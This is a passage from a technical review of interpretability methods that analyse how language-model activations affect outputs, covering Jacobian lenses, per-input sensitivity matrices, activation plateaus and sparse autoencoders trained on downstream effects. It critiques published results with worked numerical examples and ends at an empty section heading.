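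A defender of the Jacobian lens could reply that this is the wrong test. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that their lens was the worst of the three at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, which they considered acceptable because the lens is meant to find concepts the model has not yet expressed. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

The critic can partly answer this with another test in the post, which measured how well each lens predicted the next several tokens. That test should suit a method that counts later effects, but the Jacobian lens did worse again. In GPT-2-medium, its disadvantage was larger for tokens further ahead than for the nearest one. However, predicting the exact words of a continuation is different from finding an unstated intermediate step, such as "spider" in a question about legs.

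Too little data doesn't seem to explain the result, because using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text helped much more, improving the average of the early layers' median ranks from 8,320 to 408, though this was still far worse than the logit lens. A few unusual positions can evidently distort J̄ in GPT-2. Nanda's team skipped the first four tokens of each text in Qwen because their activations were unusually large, but a similar exclusion made no meaningful difference in Sonnet 4.5.

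The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the lens predicts text poorly in these models, but it does not show whether the lens's vectors capture hidden steps. To test that, one would need to find two-hop questions that GPT-2 can answer and compare swaps along Jacobian lens vectors with swaps along logit lens vectors.

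## Sensitivity measured one input at a time

An average over texts can cancel or dilute an effect that matters in only a few of them. Computing a separate sensitivity matrix for each input avoids this problem. Each matrix predicts the effect of small changes well, but the directions differ from input to input, and the predictions can be badly wrong for large changes.

### From a small step to a change in the output

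Consider one token of one text. Let h be the residual stream there, z the scores that the rest of the network gives to every token in the vocabulary, and p the probabilities that softmax computes from z. If the scores change by Δ, the probability of token i becomes pᵢe^(Δᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of pⱼe^(Δⱼ) over all tokens. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is then

KL = log Z − (mean of Δ),

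where the mean weights each token by its probability. For small changes, log Z is about the mean of Δ plus half its variance. The means cancel, which leaves the variance formula from the Gemma-4-31B analysis,

KL ≈ ½ × variance of Δ = ½ ΔᵀFΔ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

F is also the Jacobian of softmax, so a small change Δ in the scores changes the probabilities by about FΔ. Moving h a distance α along a unit vector v changes the scores by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian from h to z. Therefore

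KL ≈ (α²/2) vᵀM_h v, with M_h = JᵀFJ.

For example, suppose two tokens each have probability ½ and a step raises the first score by 1. The variance is ¼, so the predicted divergence is 0.125. The exact value is 0.120.

M_h is the sensitivity matrix M for a single input, with KL divergence instead of squared distance. J includes the gains of the final normalisation.

### Predicted and observed divergence

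Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested the formula in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They moved activations along 64 random directions, with 14 step lengths from 0.3 to 128, and compared the predicted KL divergence with the observed one. The two agreed closely at every depth tested, for the current prediction and for predictions up to 16 tokens later.

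Most of this agreement reflects differences in step length. The longest step was over 400 times the shortest, so the factor α² alone varies about 180,000-fold. Within one text, vᵀM_h v varies much less across random directions, typically by only about a quarter if M_h has about 30 equally large eigenvalues and the rest are zero. Steps along individual eigenvectors, from the most sensitive to the least, would test more directly whether M_h ranks directions correctly.

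### A few dozen effective directions

To measure how many directions share the sensitivity, Shafran and Geva used the participation ratio of the eigenvalues of M_h,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. The median ratio was 24.8 for Gemma, 47.2 for Llama, 30.1 for Mistral and 23.3 for Qwen, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. The ratio was lowest in early layers (8 to 13) and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones.

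Shafran and Geva conclude that only a low-rank subspace affects the output, but the participation ratio can't show that. If one eigenvalue is 10 and 900 others are 0.01, the ratio is about 3.6, even though the 900 small eigenvalues make up nearly half of the total. A change spread over many weak directions could still affect the output.

The low numbers are also partly due to the predictions. If only two tokens have any probability, F has rank one, so M_h has at most one nonzero eigenvalue whatever J is. But p is the same for every layer of a given text, so the rise with depth must come from J, which spans fewer layers when the step is later.

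### Three factors in the effect on a concept

A direction can change the output a great deal without promoting the concept that a researcher has in mind. Let r be a vector with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. A small step v changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by about rᵀFJv, which is the covariance of r and Jv when each token has its probability as its weight. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

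rᵀFJv = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. They tested the factors with 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, they computed a difference-in-means direction, the average activation in texts that express the concept minus the average in neutral texts. They added this direction to activations from 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor.

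| Factor | When it is small | Effect of a low value |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, σ(Jv) | Later layers barely respond to the step | 84% less promotion of the concept |
| Responsiveness, σ(r) | The concept's probability is near 0 or 1 | 95% less |
| Alignment, Corr(r, Jv) | The step mainly favours other tokens | Can suppress the concept |

The formula already implies that one low factor makes a small step ineffective. The experiment showed that the same factors also predict the effect of the larger steps researchers use for steering. In another test, Shafran and Geva steered only the quarter of positions where the product of the three factors was highest. This worked better than steering randomly chosen positions in 19 of 20 settings, with an average improvement of 44.2%.

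Capacity alone is a poor guide to how much adding a direction will affect the answer. In one example, researchers added a direction for green at different tokens of the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last token had the highest capacity but an alignment of only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the direction at "green" had a first-order effect on the answer 3.2 times as large as adding it at the last token.

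The model's responsiveness limits what any direction can do, even a perfect one. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the total probability that tokens gained went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions gave the same pattern. But 2.5% of a 100,000-token vocabulary is 2,500 tokens, which leaves room for many different continuations.

The choice of r is a weak point. Shafran and Geva had GPT-4.1-mini write the texts and counted every token that occurred in the training texts for a concept but never in the neutral ones. There were only 243 neutral sentences, so many incidental words must have been counted.

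### Whether directions carry over between texts

To find out whether one direction could serve every text, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that best promotes a concept at each input. Their formula is

v* ∝ (M_h + εI)⁻¹JᵀFr,

where ε is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different texts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar later, but in most models the average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. When the researchers used one text's direction in another text, it reached less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

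These figures probably exaggerate the differences between texts. The formula maximises the correlation with r, not the effect of a step of fixed length, so the inverse enlarges components that barely affect the output. Suppose M_h = diag(1, 0.01) in two texts, and JᵀFr is (0.3, 0.03) in one and (0.3, −0.03) in the other. These gradients are the steepest directions for increasing the concept's probability, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. Multiplying them by the inverse gives directions close to (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a similarity of −0.98.

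The transfer test has the same weakness. In this example, v* from one text has no effect on the concept in the other, while the gradient from one text reaches 70% of the best alignment in the other. Comparing the gradients would show how much the steepest directions vary. It would also allow a fairer comparison with lens vectors, which average gradients over many texts and still change answers on new prompts.

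### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

Linear probes often detect a concept along directions that later layers mostly ignore. Per unit length, difference-in-means directions had 26.4% more capacity than probe directions, which had 37.6% more than random ones. Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes", which must lie in the span of up to 128 leading eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix.

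They steered each model with these probes and had a language model rate how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Compared with ordinary probes, the median score rose by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median accuracy in detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So a concept can often be detected along several directions, and steering works much better along one that later layers respond to.

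Shafran and Geva averaged M_h over the training texts for each concept and layer before taking its eigenvectors, so the gain doesn't come from treating every input separately. The averaged subspace worked on new texts, which suggests that inputs share a useful subspace even if the best direction within it varies. Causal probes often did about as well as difference-in-means directions, which need no Jacobians. The researchers did not report a comparison with a probe restricted to the leading principal components, which would help show how much of the gain comes from sensitivity.

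### An exact linear map for a single input

The Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes around an input, but multiplying it by the input doesn't generally reproduce the output. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses a modified Jacobian that does. For example, x² can be written as x · x. Holding the first factor at 3 gives the function 3x, which has the correct value, 9, at x = 3. The ordinary derivative there is 6, and 6 × 3 is 18. However, the ordinary derivative better predicts how the function changes near x = 3. At x = 3.1, x² equals 9.61, while the tangent line gives 9.6 and 3x gives 9.3.

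Golden applies this trick throughout a transformer. The method holds three things at the values they take for the given text: the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the nonlinear gate in each MLP. Everything left is linear in the token embeddings x₁, x₂ and so on, so the final vector before the unembedding is

y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + …,

with one matrix for each token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. In models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the sum matched the output to about one part in a million. With more precise arithmetic, Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reduced the relative error to less than 10⁻¹³.

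Golden then took the SVD of each matrix. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Many of the leading left singular vectors decoded to possible next words such as "most" and "one". Across models, some decoded to words about bridges and the Golden Gate area. The right singular vectors decoded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it. A few singular values were much larger than the rest.

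Reproducing the output exactly does little to support these directions, because many matrices do so. For a single input vector x with output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) maps x exactly to y. Its only left singular vector with a nonzero singular value points along y, so that vector would also decode to the predicted word, even though the matrix contains no information about the steps between x and y.

Golden's matrices depend on which factors the method freezes as well as on the model's weights. A gated MLP computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx). Golden freezes σ(Vx), so the MLP reads along the rows of W. In Llama, σ(t) is t multiplied by a sigmoid, so one could instead freeze Wx and the sigmoid. This would reproduce the output just as exactly, but the MLP would read along the rows of V.

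Even with a fixed rule for freezing, an exact description of one input doesn't provide a basis for the layer, which needs directions that one can read on every input. Golden has to recompute the matrices for every text, and the matrix for the first token changes as the text gets longer. Nothing connects the third singular vector for one text to the third for another, so their values are not values of the same variable.

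### Jacobian spectra through depth

Measurements of ordinary Jacobians also show sensitivity narrowing to a few directions. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive blocks and calculated the effective rank of the product, defined as the exponential of the entropy of its squared singular values, scaled to sum to one. Like the participation ratio, it equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

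In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. For Gemma's 42 blocks together, it was 5.9. For OLMo's combined blocks, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training causes much of the narrowing. The true difference may be larger, because the calculation for OLMo's combined blocks kept only 512 singular values, which capped the rank at 512.

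Fernando and Guitchounts go too far when they infer that this rank limits how many independent features can pass through the network. The objection is the same as for the participation ratio. They also measured changes in the final residual stream, before the last normalisation and the unembedding. As in the first analysis of Gemma-4-31B, this could make a few directions look more dominant than they are, and so lower the ranks.

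The calculation also leaves out most of attention. Fernando and Guitchounts passed the last token's activation through each block as if it were the only token. When a head has only one token to attend to, it always gives that token an attention weight of 1, so these Jacobians can't show how a change redirects attention or affects another token. Some of the spectra come from Jacobians averaged over all 1,000 samples.

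About 98% of the eigenvalues of those averaged matrices are complex, which the paper interprets as a sign that blocks rotate information. But a random Gaussian matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would have about 51 real eigenvalues, so roughly 99% would be complex. The percentage alone is therefore weak evidence about what training produces. A matrix can also be much more sensitive to some inputs than its eigenvalues suggest. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but it stretches (0, 1) about tenfold.

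This kind of stretching seems to cause much of the narrowing. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed it from every block in Llama but kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the whole product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. They also found that one block's most amplified output directions overlap with the next block's most amplified input directions about as much as random directions do. So a strong direction in a single-layer basis won't necessarily become a strong direction in the next layer.

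### Plateaus around real activations

All of these matrices describe infinitesimal changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested larger changes in *Interim research report* by rotating activations near the start of GPT-2 small towards random directions. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose quickly. They call the flat region an activation plateau.

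A flat start alone proves little, because KL divergence is zero at the original activation and can only increase from there. But the output began changing at once when the researchers started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Real activations also had plateaus when the researchers measured distance in a late layer, and in a linear network that distance would rise in proportion to a small step. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around artificial activations that were built from the entries of a sparse autoencoder and resembled real ones in other ways.

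*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and gradually changed one text's activation into the other's in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. For others, it changed steadily. The plateaus were flatter and the switch was sharper when more layers followed the changed activation.

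Holding the MLPs' outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention layers' outputs constant made little difference. Saturated attention had been suggested as the reason LIB failed in GPT-2 small. It can produce a plateau in principle, but it wasn't the main cause in these examples. The MLPs' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and rose sharply in size at the boundary between them. A Jacobian computed on a plateau can therefore be correct for small steps without indicating that a boundary is nearby.

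The plateaus seem to conflict with Shafran and Geva's close match between predicted and observed divergence. Depth may explain part of the difference, since the clearest plateaus follow changes near the start of the network, while the earliest layer they tested was about 20% of the way through and their main comparison was at 60%. The match is also an overall one across a wide range of step lengths, so there could still be sizeable errors at particular lengths.

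### A flawed test of sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that a step towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than a step towards a random one. They took this as a sign that the network responds more strongly to directions made of its own features. Heimersheim later doubted the result because of a flaw in the comparison.

A step from the original activation x toward a target y follows y − x, so it removes part of x as well as adding part of y. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test on about two million tokens at layer 6, using differences between two other activations. These steps had less effect than those that subtracted x. Differences between real activations now had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors with the same covariance.

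Both kinds still changed the output more than steps in completely random directions. Much of the apparent sensitivity to features therefore came from removing the original activation and from the layer's uneven variance. The curves in this study typically had a plateau followed by a roughly linear rise, whereas under the local formula, doubling a step always quadruples the divergence.

### More features than a quadratic formula can favour

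The local formula has another limit that matters if layers store features in superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has three features along lines 60 degrees apart, and later layers respond equally to each. For any unit vector, the squares of its dot products with the three features add up to 1.5. The sensitivity matrix is therefore a multiple of the identity, and no direction stands out. More generally, a matrix with d rows and columns has at most d perpendicular eigenvectors, so they can't single out many more than d features.

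Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for a response that could. They modelled the effect of a finite step v as a function of

w₁|f₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · v|ᵖ + …,

where the f's are candidate feature directions and p is now an exponent. With p = 2 this is a quadratic formula like the local one. With p above 2, a mixture of two perpendicular directions needs a longer step than either one alone to have the same effect.

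Researchers rotated activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B along single directions and along mixtures of two, and recorded the rotation at which the change in a late layer passed a threshold. They then fitted p for each pair of directions. Contrastive directions come from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and MELBO directions come from a search for steps with a large effect on later layers.

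| Directions | Average exponent |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
| MELBO | 2.21 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models and with KL divergence as the measure. As the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2. The earlier mistake also doesn't affect the controls, because no direction includes the original activation.

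The effect is small, however. With an exponent of 2.42 and two equally sensitive directions, a step along an equal mixture of them needs to be only about 6% longer than a step along either one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8.

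They consider the pattern consistent with error correction, in which a network suppresses the small interference that superposition creates. Plateaus could also reflect a more general robustness that training produces. The exponent also does not yet provide a way to find features. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent returned some that did not otherwise behave like features.

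### Saturated outputs

A feature can determine a prediction and still have almost no gradient. Suppose a feature adds 10 to the score of one of two competing tokens, which gives that token a probability of 0.999. The variance of a small change in this score is proportional to 0.999 × 0.001, so the feature's direction ranks low in M_h.

| Change to the first token's score | Its new probability | KL from the local formula | Actual KL |
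|---|---|---|---|
| Add another 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Remove the original 10 | 0.043 | 0.05 | 3.13 |

The formula gives the same value for both changes because it depends only on the square of the step. It underestimates the effect of removing the feature by a factor of about 60. This asymmetry may help explain why steps that subtract the original activation had such a large effect in GPT-2. Lee and Heimersheim connect that result to an earlier Anthropic finding that deleting a feature has much more effect than doubling it.

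In Shafran and Geva's terms, the concept has low responsiveness. If its tokens have a total probability of q, σ(r) is the square root of q(1 − q), which approaches zero both when the model is almost certain of the concept (q near 1) and when the concept is almost absent (q near 0). A small gradient therefore can't distinguish a feature that has already determined the answer from one that can't affect it.

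Removing the feature distinguishes the two cases, and so do integrated gradients taken from the score without the feature to the score with it. In the example, the probability rises by 0.956 as the score changes by 10, an average slope of about 0.096, whereas the slope at the end of the path is only 0.001. Averaging M_h over texts can also help if the outcome is close in some of them and the same feature decides it.

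## Overcomplete dictionaries trained on downstream effects

If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, no basis has enough directions to give each feature its own. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose standard objective doesn't depend on later layers. Since 2024, researchers have tried at least four ways to make SAEs account for them.

### What reconstruction rewards

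An SAE turns the activation vector f into a longer list of values z, most of them zero, and rebuilds f from that list:

z = ReLU(Ef + b), f̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c.

The rows of E are the entries' reading directions, and the vectors dᵢ, usually of unit length, are their writing directions. Standard training minimises

‖f − f̂‖² + φ × (sum of the z's),

averaged over inputs. The second term pushes most values to zero. TopK SAEs leave it out and simply keep the k largest values for each token.

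The first term weights errors equally in all directions. If e = f − f̂ is small, the squared change in the network's output is about eᵀJᵀJe, so the standard objective in effect replaces JᵀJ with the identity matrix. Like PCA, an SAE with limited capacity therefore favours high-variance features and can neglect others that affect the output more.

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that the length of a random change to GPT-2's activations was only weakly correlated with the change in the model's loss. Changes of the same length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude. Gradients predicted the effect better, especially for small changes and in later layers.

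SAEs tend to split one feature into several narrower ones as they grow, so a larger dictionary may not use its extra entries for the neglected features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that widening an SAE makes its categories finer until every direction in the data has its own entry.

A good overall score can also hide large errors. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. Later layers do use the first component, so modelling it is relevant, but the result shows that a high variance score reveals little about how well an SAE reconstructs the rest of the activation vector.

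### Training on the network's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced reconstruction error with error in the model's predictions. They put f̂ in place of f, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and trained the SAE to minimise

KL divergence from the original predictions + φ × (sum of the z's).

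An SAE trained this way could lead to the right predictions even if the later layers compute them in an unusual way. A second version therefore also penalizes the squared error in the activations of every later layer. The researchers compared SAEs for the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, each starting with 46,080 entries.

| Training objective | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Increase in model's loss |
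|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

When both SAEs degraded the model's predictions equally, the end-to-end SAE used 40% as many active entries as the ordinary SAE. It took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE twice the data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably narrow the performance gap.

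The version trained only on predictions reproduced later activations much worse than the other two, and runs with different random seeds learned quite different entries. Both problems make sense if later layers don't respond to some directions. Suppose their outputs depend only on the first of two coordinates. An entry that writes along (1, c) then has the same effect for any c, so training doesn't determine c. Adding the later activations to the objective supplies some of the missing constraints, and that version learned similar entries across seeds.

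This freedom can also weaken individual entries. A unit step along (1, 0) changes the first coordinate by 1, but a unit step along (1, 1)/√2 changes it by only 0.71. When Lee and Heimersheim added the writing direction of a single entry to GPT-2's activations, neither end-to-end version affected the output more than ordinary SAEs did. At similar sparsity, the version trained only on predictions had the smallest effect. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that its entries are spread too evenly over all directions, which fits the example. So an SAE can preserve the output with few entries even if the output isn't especially sensitive to each entry's direction.

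Much of the benefit of training on downstream effects seems to come from a simple correction. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction for 475 million tokens, then on a mixture of reconstruction and KL divergence for the last 25 million. The final stage removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss that the SAE caused. In Gemma-2-2B, this schedule matched or beat using the mixture throughout at three of four sparsity levels, in about half the time, but did worse at the sparsest level, with 20 active entries. In a separate test, a rank-two adjustment to an SAE's weight matrices gave more than half the benefit of retraining all its weights. Ordinary training may therefore produce mostly suitable entries, with an error that a small shared adjustment can fix.

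### Choosing active entries by gradient

Olmo and colleagues kept reconstruction as the objective and changed which entries a TopK SAE may use. Their gradient SAE keeps the k entries with the largest values of

zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · g|),

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to f. The product zᵢ|dᵢ · g| estimates how much the loss would change without entry i. For example, let β = 100,000, and let two entries have values of 5 and 3 and gradient terms |dᵢ · g| of 0.000001 and 0.0001. An ordinary TopK SAE ranks the first higher, but the gradient SAE gives them scores of 5.5 and 33. Only the chosen entries receive training updates, so the dictionary gradually shifts towards directions that affect the loss.

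At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs damaged the model's predictions slightly less than TopK SAEs with the same number of active entries. With 32 active entries per token, 34% of the gradient SAE's dictionary was dead (never active during the test), compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE.

The largest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues used the unembedding to find the tokens that each writing direction should promote, then added the direction to the activations. With gradient SAE entries, those tokens gained over five times as much probability on average as with TopK entries, and other tokens gained less. The strongest entries of the two dictionaries had similar effects, but the gradient SAE had a higher average because fewer of its entries had almost no effect.

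A drawback of the selection rule is that an entry's value no longer depends only on the activation vector. It also depends, through the loss, on which token comes next in the text. After "The cat sat on the", different entries could be active depending on whether the next word is "mat" or "sofa", even though the model has not seen that word and its activations are identical in both cases. The rule also gives little extra weight to saturated features, because their gradients are small.

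### Sparse Jacobians between two dictionaries

Preserving the output doesn't make the connections between layers simple, which the local interaction basis had failed to do in language models. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two TopK SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output. Their objective is

(input error) + (output error) + (λ/k²) × (sum of |Jᵢⱼ|),

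where Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output entry i with respect to input entry j.

The penalty favours simpler connections because it sums the absolute values of the derivatives rather than their squares. Suppose two input entries each affect a different output entry with a derivative of 1. If we rotate the output axes by 45 degrees, all four derivatives have a size of 0.71. The sum of squares is 2 in both cases, and JᵀJ is the identity in both, so a sensitivity matrix is the same for both. The sum of absolute values, however, rises from 2 to 2.83.

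Computing this Jacobian directly would be impractical. With 32,000 entries in each dictionary, it has about a billion elements per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only k entries are active on each side. If the calculation holds the inactive ones at zero, at most k² elements can be nonzero, which is 1,024 for k = 32. For an ordinary MLP with weights W₁ and W₂, these elements are

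J = (E_out W₂) D (W₁ D_in).

Here E_out contains the reading directions of the active output entries, D_in contains the writing directions of the active input entries, and D is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. The computation takes three matrix multiplications and a few steps that need little compute, with no backward passes through the MLP. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty added about six minutes to the time needed to train two.

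Farnik and colleagues tested models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With a suitable λ, the Jacobian had far fewer large elements than with ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction and the models' predictions were only slightly worse. Increasing λ further mainly damaged the output dictionary. Measures dominated by the largest elements stayed about the same, so the penalty made the Jacobian sparser rather than shrinking every element equally.

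Derivatives describe only small changes, so the researchers also subtracted 1 from active input entries, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the output entry changed almost exactly as much as the derivative predicted. In most exceptions, the derivative was near zero but the output entry changed a lot, typically because the input value was close to a threshold. These tests cover one MLP and one input entry at a time, so they don't conflict with the plateaus and sharp boundaries that appear across many layers.

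One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410M linked an input entry and an output entry that both activate on the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" in "didn't". Farnik and colleagues found most of the strongest pairs interpretable, but consider how to interpret them properly an unsolved problem. A pair with the same meaning on both sides shows that the MLP responds to a feature, but not what the MLP computes from that feature.

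### The comparison with random networks

Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers with random weights. The Jacobians were substantially sparser in trained networks than in random ones, for both ordinary SAEs and Jacobian SAEs. The penalty also had a much larger effect in trained networks. Earlier work had found that ordinary SAEs score about equally well on automated interpretability in trained and random networks, so a sparse Jacobian seems to reflect learned structure that those scores miss.

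The size of the difference between trained and random networks is less certain, because Farnik and colleagues counted Jacobian elements above fixed thresholds, and random weights can change a Jacobian's overall scale as well as its sparsity. Their check on the largest elements compared the two kinds of SAE rather than trained and random networks. Rescaling each Jacobian to the same total size before counting would separate scale from sparsity.

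*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tested the connections between dictionaries in a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters by removing them, weakest first, and measuring how the model's predictions changed. Across the MLPs, Jacobian SAEs were 8.5% better than TopK SAEs overall. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers, 14.1% worse in the last, and several times worse in the first, which contributed little to the total.

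Jacobian SAEs could not train effectively across whole transformer blocks. Fillingham and colleagues had more success with "staircase" SAEs, which let later dictionaries reuse entries from earlier ones. These improved the score by about 60% when adjusted for the number of possible connections. But staircase SAEs have more possible connections, and the unadjusted score across MLPs with the skip connection included was worse in three of the four layers.

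### Live and quiet directions

Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, leave the training objective alone and change the activations instead. They compute the averaged Jacobian J̄ from a layer to the end of the network, using 1,000 prompts of at most 64 tokens, and take its SVD. In Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, they call the space spanned by the top 1,536 right singular vectors "live" and the remaining 768 dimensions "quiet". If the columns of V are the live vectors, the shaped activation is

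h_live = VVᵀh.

They first tested the shaped activations without an SAE, at layers 12 and 20. A probe classified text using only 1 to 32 coordinates of the activation vector. On the 36 tasks of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, shaped activations gave higher accuracy than the originals at both layers, for live spaces of 768, 1,152, 1,536 and 1,792 dimensions. On a broader set of 113 tasks, shaping made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20.

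Removing the quiet part therefore makes some information easier to find in a few coordinates. Sensitivity may not be the reason, because any projection mixes the original coordinates and may dilute unusually large ones. Projecting onto the top 1,536 principal components, or onto a random subspace of the same size, would be a suitable comparison.

Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues then combined shaping with a new architecture, the matched filter SAE. It applies a learned linear map W_e and a shift to the activations, takes dot products of the result with unit vectors, and keeps the k largest positive products. It then rebuilds the vector from the same unit vectors and applies a second linear map W_d. A dictionary entry with unit vector u reads along W_eᵀu and writes along W_d u, so one shared matrix converts every writing direction into its reading direction. In the interaction basis this matrix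 is G⁻¹, while here training chooses it to reduce reconstruction error.

With 16,384 entries, the new SAE beat the available alternatives on SAEBench whether or not the activations were shaped, and most of the improvement came from the new architecture. The researchers conclude that shaping helped slightly at very tight feature budgets and not at larger ones, but their detailed results are less regular. At layer 12, shaping helped consistently with 80 active entries but made little difference with 40, the tighter budget. At layer 20, it made little difference with either.

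The quiet directions also affect the model's predictions. Setting the activations to zero increases the model's loss, and the table shows how much of that increase each replacement avoids. At 100%, the model predicts as well as with its original activations.

| Replacement for the activations | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Live part, no SAE | 95% | 92% |
| SAE on original activations, 40 active entries | 98% | 97% |
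| SAE on live part, 40 active entries | 93% | 89% |
| The same SAE plus the exact quiet part | 99% | 99% |

Dropping the lowest-ranked third of the dimensions damages predictions more than compressing the activation vector into 40 entries. J̄ may rank some of these directions low because their effects have opposite signs in different texts. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues also took the SVD without the final normalisation's gains or the unembedding, an omission that had misranked directions in Gemma-4-31B. Keeping two thirds of the dimensions limits the harm from such errors but evidently doesn't remove it. A split based on the sensitivity matrix M, with the gains included, would avoid both problems.

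### Better preserved behaviour or better features?

End-to-end training clearly preserves more of the model's behaviour with fewer entries. There is much weaker evidence that taking later layers into account makes the entries easier to interpret.

| Method | Test | Result against ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, with later activations | A language model predicts an entry's values from a description | No difference at similar sparsity |
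| Gradient | Three people judge whether an entry has one meaning | Similar |
| Jacobian | A language model judges which highlighted tokens fit a description | Similar |

When Braun and colleagues matched SAEs by how much they damaged the model's predictions, the end-to-end SAEs scored higher in two of three layers. But they had only about half as many active entries, and their advantage disappeared at equal sparsity, so it probably came from using fewer entries rather than from finding clearer ones. In the human ratings by Olmo and colleagues, end-to-end SAEs scored slightly below the other two types.

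Karvonen found a larger drop in SAEs trained throughout on reconstruction and KL divergence. They preserved predictions about as well as SAEs trained this way only in a short final stage, but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests. One of these tests measures whether changing an entry can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. Karvonen points out that the network's real features may be more entangled than these tests reward, so a more faithful dictionary might score lower. That is possible, but the tests would then provide no evidence that end-to-end entries are better.

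A small gain in probing accuracy, like the one from shaping, is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose writing directions were random and fixed during training scored 0.709 on probes that used one entry, compared with 0.766 for fully trained SAEs. Yet they explained only 27% of the variance, compared with 81% for the fully trained ones.

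### The cost of leaving a basis behind

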